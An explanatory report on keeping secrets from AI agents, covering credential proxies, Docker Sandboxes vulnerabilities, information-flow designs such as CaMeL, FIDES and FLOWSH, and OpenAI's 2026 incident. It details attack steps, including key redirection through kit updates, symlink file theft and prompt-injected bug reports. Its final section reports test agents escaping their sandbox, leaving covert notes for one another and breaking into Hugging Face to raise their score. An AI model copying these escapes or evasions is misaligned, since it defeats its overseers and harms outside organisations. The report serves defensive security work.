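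Neither arrangement prevents domain fronting or uploads to an approved site. To stop these, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate to the program in the sandbox, reads the request, and opens a separate encrypted connection to the real site. This should also block AIR's attack, because the agent's certificate would reach only the proxy, although Smalley's article does not mention a test of this. Programs that keep their own list of trusted certificates fail until someone reconfigures them, and legitimate services that require a client certificate may stop working. The proxy also becomes a valuable target because it decrypts every request.

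Once the proxy can read requests, the operator can write narrower rules. One of Vercel's examples allows only submissions to a particular part of an API. GitLab advises blocking a package proxy's administrative pages, because a program that downloads packages never needs them. Tuttle recommends allowing a single storage area instead of the storage provider's whole network.

These rules take the most work because someone has to learn which requests each service needs and update the list when the service changes. The rules are also easy to get wrong. In Vercel's system, a request that matches no rule still reaches the approved domain, so the operator has to add a final rule that rejects all other requests.

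Restricting which account the agent can use protects against an attacker who supplies their own key. Vercel's proxy can replace whatever key the agent sends with the owner's, so that uploads go to the owner's account. This works well for a private storage service but less well for GitHub, where the owner's account can also post publicly and anyone can read a comment without a key.

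## Docker Sandboxes and Corvic's vault: keys that stay outside the sandbox

An agent doesn't need to hold its owner's key if a credential proxy outside the sandbox can insert the key into the agent's requests. The agent works with a placeholder that is useless to a thief. Docker Sandboxes works this way, and Corvic Security Vault, a commercial product that connects agents to outside services, is similar. In autumn 2026, Corvic's own researchers tested their vault and found no leaks, while an outside researcher found that Docker's proxy would send real keys to an attacker's server.

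### From placeholder to key

In Docker's design, the agent runs in a microVM on the developer's computer. The developer stores each key on the host, normally in the operating system's encrypted password store, and the agent sees only a value such as "proxy-managed". Docker's *Architecture* follows one request through the system. If the agent calls Anthropic's API, for example, the steps are:

1. A program in the microVM prepares the request and puts the placeholder in the header where Anthropic expects a key.
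2. The request leaves the microVM and reaches the proxy on the host.
3. The proxy checks whether the network policy allows the destination, and goes no further if it doesn't.
4. The proxy looks up the key for this service.
5. The proxy overwrites the placeholder with the real key and sends the request to Anthropic.
6. Anthropic's reply returns to the agent through the proxy.

HTTPS encrypts the headers, so the proxy has to decrypt the request using the method described in the previous section. A filter that reads only the SNI field could carry out the third step but not the fifth.

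According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy doesn't insert keys into unencrypted HTTP requests, which anyone along the route could read. For services that Docker doesn't support directly, developers can set up a "custom secret" by listing the sites and headers that should receive it. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key only in those headers. If it also did this in request bodies, an agent could publish the key by posting a comment containing the placeholder on an approved site.

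Overwriting the header should also stop an agent from uploading data to an attacker's account with the attacker's key, but some services accept a key in more than one header. *Docker Sandboxes*, a stack.watch list of published vulnerabilities, includes a flaw from October 2026 (CVE-2026-105452) in which the proxy inserted the owner's key but left an unfamiliar key in another header. Some services could then treat the request as coming from the attacker's account.

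The proxy can also fetch a key by running a program on the host, such as a password manager's command-line tool. Docker warns developers to keep these programs outside any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise the agent could replace the program and wait for the host to run it, as in the attack on Cursor's Python extension.

### When a service repeats the key

A service might return an error message that includes the headers it received. The real key would then pass back through the proxy and into the agent's context.

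For custom secrets, Docker's proxy searches the reply's headers and body for the key and masks it, whether it appears as plain text, in Base64, or in the forms it takes inside JSON data or a web address. The proxy already has the key it just sent, so it can search for that key directly, whereas a filter on a tool's output has to infer which strings are secret.

The proxy also blocks replies that it can't search completely. If a program requests a file in pieces, a key might start in one piece and end in the next, so Docker's proxy returns an error instead of passing on a partial reply. It does the same with replies in an encoding it doesn't support.

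Docker says masking can't guarantee secrecy. The service might split the key between two fields or otherwise transform it, and the proxy doesn't inspect messages sent over WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open. Masking can also damage a reply so that the program can't read it.

Docker describes this search only for custom secrets. A developer who stores an Anthropic or GitHub key in the standard way seems to depend on those companies not to include the key in their responses. Relying on this is reasonable with a large provider, but less so with a small company's internal API.

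For OAuth logins, which give a program tokens after the user signs in, the host handles the sign-in and Docker's proxy hides the new tokens from the sandbox. CVE-2026-105570, also disclosed in October, let code in the sandbox bypass this protection by changing the capitalisation of the login server's name. DNS ignores capitalisation, so the request still reached the right server, but the proxy's case-sensitive check didn't match the name. If the user then completed the login, the real tokens could enter the sandbox.

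### CVE-2026-136998: one approval for any destination

Docker Sandboxes configures each agent with a package called a kit, which also specifies the keys the agent needs and the domains that should receive them. Docker supplies kits for well-known agents, and other people can publish their own. Since version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, Docker has asked developers to approve a third-party kit's use of a key. It shows them the requested domains and saves their answer.

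On 30 November, Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* disclosed that an update to an approved kit could redirect the key. Endor Labs sells software security tools, and its researcher Peyton Kennedy found the flaw. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026) explains that Docker saved the list of approved domains but never checked it. The attack works as follows:

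1. A developer installs a third-party kit that asks to send the Anthropic key to api.anthropic.com, and approves the request.
2. The kit's author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, publishes a new version at the same address. It names the attacker's server as the destination for the key.
3. The developer creates another sandbox, and Docker loads the new version. Docker finds an existing approval for "anthropic" and doesn't ask again.
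4. When the sandbox sends a request with the placeholder to the attacker's server, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key.

Kennedy demonstrated this with a dummy key and a server on his own computer. The approval still applied after he deleted the sandbox. He also found that the new version could add the attacker's server to the network allowlist without a prompt. Egress control should have blocked the unfamiliar server, but it took its rules from the same kit.

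This attack doesn't require the model to follow planted instructions. The proxy is the confused deputy, because it keeps the developer's key out of the agent's reach but lets the kit's author, an outsider, decide where to send it. Similarly, Semantic Kernel let the model choose where the host saved a file.

*Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026) lists 13 built-in services that used the faulty code, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google. Kennedy tested only Anthropic. Stored keys are available to every sandbox on the computer by default, so the thief would usually get the developer's main key for that service.

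Kennedy and Docker scored the flaw differently. Kennedy first gave it 9.3 on CVSS 3.1, treating it as a network attack, then corrected the score to 8.2. On CVSS 4.0, he gave it 6.9, while Docker's record, copied in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), gives 5.6. Unlike Kennedy, Docker didn't count harm to the account that the key opens. Kennedy's choice seems better, because an API key is valuable only for the access it gives.

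Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on the day of Kennedy's report. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *请升级：Docker沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响OpenAI、GitHub等AI服务* (2026), the proxy now enforces the approved destinations, with separate lists for API keys and OAuth. It treats an approval with no destinations as missing. Downgrading is not a good alternative, because versions before 0.43.0 apparently didn't ask for approval at all.

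Docker still records approvals by service name, so an updated kit can probably keep using a key at an approved domain without a new prompt. The kit's author could no longer collect the key this way, but could still run up the developer's bill or use a GitHub token to change repositories. Endor Labs advises developers to review a kit again if they run it repeatedly from an address whose contents can change. Pinning the kit to an exact version would be more reliable, but developers would then have to install security updates themselves.

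The Hacker News knew of no real attacks. SC Media advises developers to replace their keys if they see suspicious activity. But Docker's log recorded only that a connection was allowed, not that the proxy had inserted a key, so a developer would have to notice an unfamiliar domain in the log or strange charges on the account. Anyone who used a third-party kit that changed between 15 September and the upgrade might as well replace their keys, which usually takes a few minutes.

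### CVE-2026-103916: a file copy that followed links

The proxy protects only the keys that the developer has given to Docker. Most developers' computers hold other secrets, such as SSH keys and cloud credentials, in ordinary files. Kennedy had earlier found a flaw that could expose these files through the command for copying files between the host and the sandbox.

The agent and the developer normally share the project folder, and the agent can create symbolic links in it. stack.watch's copy of the vulnerability record describes how a link could mislead the copy command:

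1. Code in the sandbox replaces an item in the project folder with a link to the location of, say, the developer's SSH key. If the code opens the link itself, it gets nowhere, because inside the microVM the link leads to the microVM's own files.
2. The developer later copies that item into the sandbox. The copy command runs on the host, where the same link leads to the real key.
3. The command reads the key with the developer's permissions and puts it in the sandbox.

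Copying an item out of the sandbox could also overwrite a host file outside the project, a flaw that scored 8.4. The attack works only if the developer copies the right item, but an agent could easily suggest that in a message.

Docker completed the fix in version 0.51.0 on 3 November. Docker's release notes state that links in shared folders can no longer lead the copy command elsewhere on the host. On Windows, the fix also covers drive letters that stand in for folders.

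Resolving the link before the copy, as the Semantic Kernel fix does, isn't always enough. The agent is still running, so it can swap a folder for a link after the host checks the path but before the host uses it. Docker had this problem in another component, which connects programs in the sandbox to sockets on the host (CVE-2026-79994). A program that copies files can avoid the problem by opening the file first, then checking and reading the open file instead of looking up the name again.

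Links played a part in four of the 12 vulnerabilities that stack.watch lists for Docker Sandboxes in 2026, a count that doesn't include the kit flaw. One of the four, CVE-2026-17106, is a file-copying flaw described in Imperva's *CopyEscape*. It let a malicious container or sandbox write outside the folder the user had chosen for the copy.

On Linux computers without a password store, Docker saves the proxy's keys in a file that any program with the developer's permissions can read. Before a copying flaw was fixed, a link to that file could presumably have brought the real keys into the sandbox.

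### Testing Corvic's vault

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a credential proxy works as claimed. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault they tested.

In Corvic's system, an administrator creates a "connector" for each service, containing the credential and the address of the site that may receive it. The agent's code gets only the connector's name. When the code sends a request to that site, the vault adds the credential where the code can't read it, so the agent doesn't need a placeholder.

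Kenney and colleagues claim four security properties for this design and looked for evidence from inside the sandbox:

| Property | What they tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code can't see the credential | Searched 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations and the headers of the code's own requests | They found no credential |
| The vault sends the credential only to its intended site | Called GitHub, three sites that repeat whatever they receive, and unrelated APIs | GitHub accepted the request, and they saw no sign of the credential elsewhere |
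| The sandbox has no cloud identity of its own | Contacted the metadata addresses of Amazon's and Google's clouds | Both requests timed out |
| The company manages credentials in one place | They report no separate test | |

The request to GitHub was a positive control. It had to succeed, because a sandbox with no working network would leak nothing and pass every other test. The requests to OpenAI's API and to sites that echo requests back were negative controls. If the vault had attached the GitHub token to every request, the echo sites' responses would have included it. OpenAI's API responded that the request had no authentication, as expected.

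All 16 probes gave the result the researchers had specified in advance. But one of the two connectors didn't work. It was for FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. FRED requires the key in the web address, but the connector was configured to send it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues scored function and security separately, so this failure didn't count for or against the vault's security. They conclude that storing credentials centrally doesn't ensure that they are configured correctly.

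The failure also makes the key's absence from their other tests with that connector less meaningful, because without a successful request to FRED, they had no direct evidence that the vault was attaching the key to anything. The GitHub tests are more convincing because the GitHub connector passed both kinds of control.

Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the probes themselves, ran them on one day and tested only two connectors. They also didn't test a service that an attacker had taken over. Such a service receives the real key by design and could return it in a reply or store it.

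They also didn't test redirects, in which a site sends the caller to another address. If the agent's program follows the redirect, the proxy can check the new address like any other. If the proxy follows it automatically and keeps the key attached, the key may go to a site nobody approved.

The probes also left the connectors' settings unchanged. Docker's flawed version would probably have passed similar tests, because it sent keys only to the domains the kit named. The problem appeared when someone changed the kit after approval. A more useful test would approve one destination, switch to another and check whether the key goes to the new one.

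### Misusing a key without stealing it

A credential proxy would have prevented the theft from the deployment agent in the first section, because the agent would have printed only a placeholder that was useless to the attacker. But the attacker could instead have written a bug report that persuaded the agent to publish a release with malicious code or paste private settings into a public comment. The proxy would have added the GitHub token to either request, because GitHub was an approved destination.

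Misuse of this kind is usually easier to contain than theft of a key, which works from anywhere until it expires or its owner revokes it. The misuse stops when the operator shuts down the agent, and the agent's requests pass through the proxy, which can record or refuse them.

Misuse can turn into theft if the agent has permission to create credentials. Many services let an administrator create a new key, which the service returns in its reply. Docker's masking searches for the key the proxy inserted, so it wouldn't recognise a new one. An agent with enough access could also add the attacker's login key to the account. Few coding tasks need these permissions, so operators should remove them first.

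Docker can connect the sandbox to an SSH agent, a program on the host that holds private keys and signs requests with them. Code in the sandbox can't copy a key, but it can ask the agent for signatures. It can use these to log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network policy allows, or to sign a code change in the developer's name. Docker turns this connection on by default, although kits in its newest format have to request it.

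Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement, rather than measurements, to score how much their vault reduces different threats. They multiplied likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. For a key pasted into a prompt, the score fell from 25 to 4. For a connector with too many permissions, it fell only from 20 to 15, because the vault doesn't change what the credential allows. For prompt injection, it fell from 25 to 12, which seems generous, since planted instructions can still direct the agent to do anything the connector permits.

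### Narrow and short-lived tokens

Operators can limit the damage from both theft and misuse by giving the proxy a token with fewer permissions. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, and access tied to an individual user instead of a shared administrator account. An agent that only sorts bug reports could use a token that lets it read and label issues in one repository.

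Docker's documentation suggests that developers supply GitHub access by reusing the token from GitHub's command-line tool. This is convenient, but according to The Hacker News, Kennedy notes that a typical developer's token can write to their repositories. An agent working on one project could then change the others. Creating a token for each project takes more effort, and the agent will sometimes fail because it lacks a permission nobody expected it to need. That seems worthwhile when the agent reads text written by strangers. Docker also lets developers limit a stored key to one sandbox, which keeps a powerful token away from agents that don't need it.

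Giving tokens a short lifetime helps mainly against theft. If a token expires after 15 minutes, a copy in an old log is harmless. Short lifetimes do much less against misuse, because the proxy can keep supplying fresh tokens while the agent runs. They also give limited protection against a thief who acts quickly. In the Gemini CLI attack, the stolen login was temporary, but its permissions were broad enough for the attacker to move to more powerful accounts before it expired.

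Docker's proxy can run a command on the host to get a new token, but it reuses that token for 55 minutes by default. A developer whose tokens expire sooner has to shorten that period, or the agent's requests will start to fail.

### Approving single actions

Even a narrow token may permit actions that are only sometimes appropriate. An agent that publishes releases needs a token that allows publishing, and the same token would let it publish a malicious release. Kenney and colleagues recommend that a person approve actions such as deletions, payments, publication and changes to permissions. For other requests, they want ordinary software outside the model to check the destination, the request type and whether the user is entitled to make the request.

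A credential proxy is a good place for these checks because it already reads each request and can withhold the key, but it still has to determine what the request does. In many APIs, the HTTP method shows whether a request reads or changes data. In GitHub's GraphQL API, however, both kinds of request normally use the same method and address, so the proxy has to interpret the body to distinguish them.

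The approval also has to cover one specific action. Docker's kit flaw shows the risk of a looser record. The developer agreed to send a key to Anthropic, but the software recorded only their approval of "anthropic". An approval to publish a release should therefore specify the repository and the exact files, and expire after one use. If the agent changes a file afterwards, the proxy should require a new approval.

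People approve most prompts without much thought, as Anthropic found with Claude Code, so approval prompts work best when they are limited to a few serious actions and show the actual request.

An agent that runs overnight has no one to ask for approval. If a third-party kit requests a key that no one has approved, Docker starts an unattended sandbox without that key. Operators can handle risky actions similarly by having the agent prepare a release overnight and a person publish it in the morning. This delays the release by a few hours, but the agent never needs permission to publish.

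## CaMeL and FIDES: tracking where a secret may go

A credential proxy can keep a key away from an agent, but not the customer records or private code that the agent has to read to do its job. Information-flow control tries to protect such data. It labels each value with who may receive it, keeps the label attached as the agent uses the value, and checks the label before any data leaves the system. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, apply this technique to AI agents. They work best when each tool does one known thing, and much less well once a secret enters a shell.

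### Labels and how they combine

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave the technique a mathematical form. The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a lowest label that is at least as strict as both. If a ⊑ b means that b is at least as strict as a, and a ⊔ b is that lowest shared label, there are two rules:

- Data x may flow to a destination d only if label(x) ⊑ label(d).
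- If a program makes z from x and y, then label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y).

A public web page has the lowest label, so only public data may go there.

Agent designs often label data with the set of people allowed to read it, where a smaller set is stricter. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The agent may send the summary only if every recipient is in that set.

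Alongside the reader label, which limits where a secret can go, a second label records whether the data is trusted. Anything made partly from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. This label prevents a stranger's text from controlling what the agent does.

### CaMeL: a program written in advance

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with an agent that looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message:

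1. The planning model reads the user's request but none of the channel's messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the channel's messages in a variable and records where they came from and who may read them.
3. The program passes the messages to the second model, which has no tools. This model returns an email address, which inherits the messages' labels.
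4. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

Instructions planted in the channel can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads them. They could still make the second model return the attacker's address. A policy against sending messages to untrusted addresses would block that, but it would also block the legitimate request, because Bob's real address came from the same channel.

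### FIDES: hiding data until the agent needs it

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a design from Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does:

1. A tool returns data with labels. If a label is stricter than that of the model's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
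2. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, for example to forward three emails.
3. To learn something about the contents, the model can ask a second model that has no tools. FIDES can restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no.
4. The planning model can also open the variable and read it. Its context then takes on the stricter label, which limits what it can do afterwards.
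5. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels. A consequential action, such as a payment, requires a trusted context and trusted arguments. A call that sends data out requires every recipient to be a permitted reader.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a policy can reasonably let it influence an action. If the question is whether an email requests a meeting, an attacker might force a "yes" but could not use that answer to tell the agent to email a password.

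FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL when the next step depends on what the agent finds. A CaMeL program can branch on a result, but only in ways the planner wrote beforehand, so it is poorly suited to a request to complete whatever is on a to-do list. FIDES can open the list, but it may then need approval for each task.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. With GPT-4o as the model, the results were:

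| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Office tasks completed | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack tasks completed | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged, including all three successes it had counted against FIDES. The resulting count of zero is also less surprising because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a developer has to guess which data an attacker will use.

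Better models reduce the loss in task completion. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. With o1 and no label checks, it came within 6.3% of the ordinary agent across all tasks. Much of the loss with GPT-4o therefore came from the model handling variables badly.

In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands, who built a competing system, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. It completed 32 of 48 runs without its policies and 18 of 48 with them. Only one in 240 attacks succeeded without the policies, and none succeeded with them. In about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a step that the planner would never include, so separating the two models was usually enough to stop the attack. The policies matter more when the plan already contains a dangerous step, such as a payment whose recipient an attacker could change.

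Many of the lost banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as a bill. Garby and colleagues' agent can mark the file's contents as trusted when it writes its program, before reading them. It completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by replacing the bill with a false one. Labels can't prevent this, because the real bill and the false one come from the same place.

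Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons like these overrate the ordinary agent, because in practice a person has to approve its consequential actions. They built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model information about the policies so that it can avoid violating them. Using o3-mini, with nobody available to approve actions, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

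Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the user has to read the whole email carefully, because the approval also covers any instructions hidden in it.

### The deployment agent with labels

The deployment agent described at the start read a public bug report, printed its environment variables and sent the GitHub token to an attacker's page. Suppose the company instead gives it separate, labelled tools for these steps. The token is labelled as readable only by GitHub's login system, and the bug report is labelled as public but untrusted.

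The agent reads the report, so its context becomes untrusted. It then prints the environment, which the policy allows because nothing has left yet. The context now contains both the report and the token, so its permitted readers are

{everyone} ∩ {GitHub's login system} = {GitHub's login system}

The labels then decide what the agent can do next:

| Tool call | Who would receive the data | Result |
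|---|---|---|
| Send the listing to the diagnostics page | The page's owner | Refused, because the owner is not a permitted reader |
| Post the listing as a comment on the bug report | Everyone | Refused, because most recipients are not permitted readers |
| Use the token to log in to GitHub | GitHub's login system | Allowed |
| Publish a release | GitHub's users | Refused without approval, because the context is untrusted |

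Refusing the comment is the clearest advantage over a list of approved domains, which would allow it. But the last refusal would also stop a release that the engineer had requested. To avoid this, the agent could leave the bug report in a variable and ask the second model only whether the report describes the same error.

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a very similar attack, in which a bug report contains instructions for an agent to post the contents of a .env file as a comment. The framework lets the agent read the file but then blocks the comment because the context contains private data.

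The labels don't necessarily keep the token from the company that runs the model. Costa and colleagues treat calls to the model as harmless and check policies only before tool calls. FIDES could hide the token in a variable, but in their tests they hid only untrusted data, not secrets.

### When the secret enters a shell

The example assumes that the harness can identify which tool output contains the token. With a shell, it usually can't, because a single command can open any readable file, pass the contents through several programs and print something that looks unrelated to the file. To be safe, the tracker has to give everything the command produces the strictest label of anything the command might have read.

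The label still applies when a program has disguised a key, which a search of the output could miss. But the label also covers harmless output. If a test program opens a file containing a database password and prints "12 tests passed", the agent can't post that result publicly without approval.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, reduce this problem by observing what each command actually does. Their shell, developed at Microsoft, records which files a command opens and sends its network traffic through a proxy. The label for the command is then

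label(context) ⊔ labels of the files it opened ⊔ labels of the sites it contacted

FLOWSH applies this label to the command's printed output and to every file it changes. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes, then either applies them or asks the user. It checks network requests before they leave because they can't be recalled.

Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with an unrestricted shell and with a simpler tracker that marks all shell output as secret and untrusted. They used GPT-6.2 Sol on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and on 17 office and programming tasks of their own:

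| | Unrestricted shell | Simple tracker | FLOWSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, with approvals: runs completed | 77.5% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Terminal-Bench: approvals per completed run | 9.7 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench, no approvals: runs completed | 77.9% | 21.3% | 61.8% |
| Their own tasks, no approvals: runs completed | 94.1% | 35.3% | 58.8% |
| Attacks on their own tasks, no approvals: success rate | 100% | 0% | 0% |

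The attack test was demanding. Once planted text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote.

However, the Terminal-Bench figures are weak evidence of how well FLOWSH protects secrets, because the researchers labelled all the task files as trusted and public. On their own tasks that involved both confidential and untrusted data, as the deployment agent's does, FLOWSH completed only 6 of 27 runs without approvals and 21 with them. The test's approver never made a mistake, though, and Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether FLOWSH's more detailed prompts help real users decide correctly.

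FLOWSH also stops every background process when a command ends, so an agent can't leave a test server running. In timing tests, each command takes 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 second in the unrestricted shell.

FLOWSH's network rules apply to whole sites, so they treat a login to GitHub and a public comment the same if both use the same address. If the token's label permits that address, a shell command could post the token there. Kim and colleagues suggest that FLOWSH could manage credentials itself and use them to judge what a request can do, but they haven't built this. For now, a credential proxy is a better way to protect the token, and the labels can protect the other private data.

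### Labels that only get stricter

Labels tend to become stricter as an agent works, a problem called label creep. *Filament* (2026), a system for the programming language Rust, can often avoid this by restoring the earlier label when a program leaves a branch that depended on a secret. A model's context has no boundary like the end of a branch, because anything in it may influence the next output. Microsoft warns that once an untrusted bug report enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes the report.

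Starting a new conversation clears the context but not the files. FLOWSH stores each label with its file, so a secret keeps its label when the agent saves it and reads it back later. But if a build log picks up a strict label, every command that opens the log gets that label too.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated different arrangements of agents and found that better design reduces label creep but can't eliminate it. The paper concludes that agents also need declassification, which means deliberately loosening a secret's label. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because whether the agent may share a secret depends on the situation. They prefer that a person approve each call that would send the secret out. This is safer, but it brings back some of the approval prompts that the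 labels were supposed to remove.

### Leaks that the labels miss

FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but an observer can still learn something from which tools the agent calls, or when. If an agent posts a comment only when a customer's balance is high, the comment reveals that the balance is high even if it contains nothing about money. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

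CaMeL does try to track such decisions, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. A program could reveal whether a balance is above some limit as follows:

1. The program sets two public variables, A and B, to true.
2. If the balance is above the limit, the program sets A to false. CaMeL marks A as secret.
3. If A is still true, the program sets B to false.
4. If B is still true, the program sends an email.

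If the balance is high, the program skips the change in step 3, so CaMeL never marks B as secret and the email is sent. If the balance is low, A is still public and B becomes false, so no email is sent. B reveals the answer in both cases but keeps its public label.

CaMeL also retries after a failed attempt, but it doesn't track the retry loop. Each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret by whether a policy refuses it, so a program could leak the 240-bit key from the earlier example in about 240 attempts. An outside attacker would struggle to exploit either gap, because CaMeL's planner writes the program without reading outside text. Both gaps matter more if the planning model misbehaves.

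The usual policy for sending data also makes a deliberate exception when the context is fully trusted. It then lets an agent send a secret to someone who isn't a permitted reader, on the assumption that the user wanted this. An agent that oversteps could therefore leak a secret even without an attacker. Kim and colleagues note that developers can remove the exception, but this would require more approvals.

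Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three connected agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read job applicants' details from a database that contained planted instructions. A coordinating agent pasted a summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the details to the attacker. The test used no policies, so a rule about permitted readers might have stopped the email.

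On the benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL on each agent, and none succeeded when untrusted data went through a separate channel. For a company that connects several agents, protecting each one with CaMeL therefore doesn't guarantee that it protects the connected system.

### Writing the policies

Someone has to label every source of data and decide what each tool may receive. In Microsoft's framework, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads passwords, the framework could let the agent post the passwords. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted and private would be safer, but a developer would then have to label many harmless tools before the agent could do much. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should at least make untrusted the default.

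Models can do some of this work. *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces policies through the operating system, used a Codex agent to turn 607 plain-language policies into rules. This cost about $0.03 per policy, compared with an estimated $11 for a software engineer to write one rule. All the rules compiled, but that doesn't show they are correct, and somebody still had to decide on the policies.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks some policies against the planner's program before any tool runs. For example, a company might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program omits that step, CaMeLoT shows the planner how the program could break the rule and prompts it for a new version. This keeps the agent from working for an hour before a policy blocks it. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. CaMeL still handles checks that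 depend on actual values, such as whether a recipient may read a message, while the program runs.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends using labels in addition to narrow permissions, not in place of them. A company could start by labelling the few files that contain secrets and the few tools that publish anything, as long as it treats outside text as untrusted. For the deployment agent, that would mean labelling the .env file and the tools that post comments, publish releases and fetch web pages.

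## OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 incidents: agents leaving test environments

In July 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to improve their score. No outsider directed them, whereas in most of the attacks described so far, an outsider planted instructions or supplied a malicious add-on. Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems during tests.

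Both companies turn off some safeguards for these tests to measure the most their models can do. The test environment therefore has to confine a capable agent whose assigned task is to break into computers.

### An approved service as the way out

In OpenAI's ExploitGym test, an agent has to find and exploit a flaw in a program. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, which was supposed to keep it off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents could still install software through Artifactory, a package proxy that OpenAI ran inside its research network.

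The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which OpenAI had assumed would only deliver packages. One agent also took control of the virtual machine containing its sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked that agent's first attempt to connect to the internet, so the agent also went through Artifactory. This setup broke Lampson's transitivity rule, because OpenAI had confined the agents much more tightly than the service they called.

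### Two months of warnings

The agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring, and OpenAI's staff noticed some of this at the time:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in Artifactory, at first to ask for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access at about this time |
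| 27 June | Set off an alert by scanning the research network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory, which went offline | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July |

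OpenAI had given many agents the same Artifactory credential, which let them write files that other agents could read, so the first message board did not depend on a security flaw. OpenAI removed the shared credential in July, but the agents found another way to leave messages in the rebuilt service.

The June alert looks like OpenAI's best missed opportunity to act sooner. The staff who investigated it knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or did not grasp its significance, when the company repaired the service in early July. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

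### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

OpenAI confirms that credentials were central to the break-in. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Other agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's VPN, cloud accounts and messaging platform. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data refers to its own customers.

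A credential proxy at OpenAI would not have protected the first of these keys, because they belonged to other people and were already public. Their owners could have revoked them, but only if they knew about the exposure.

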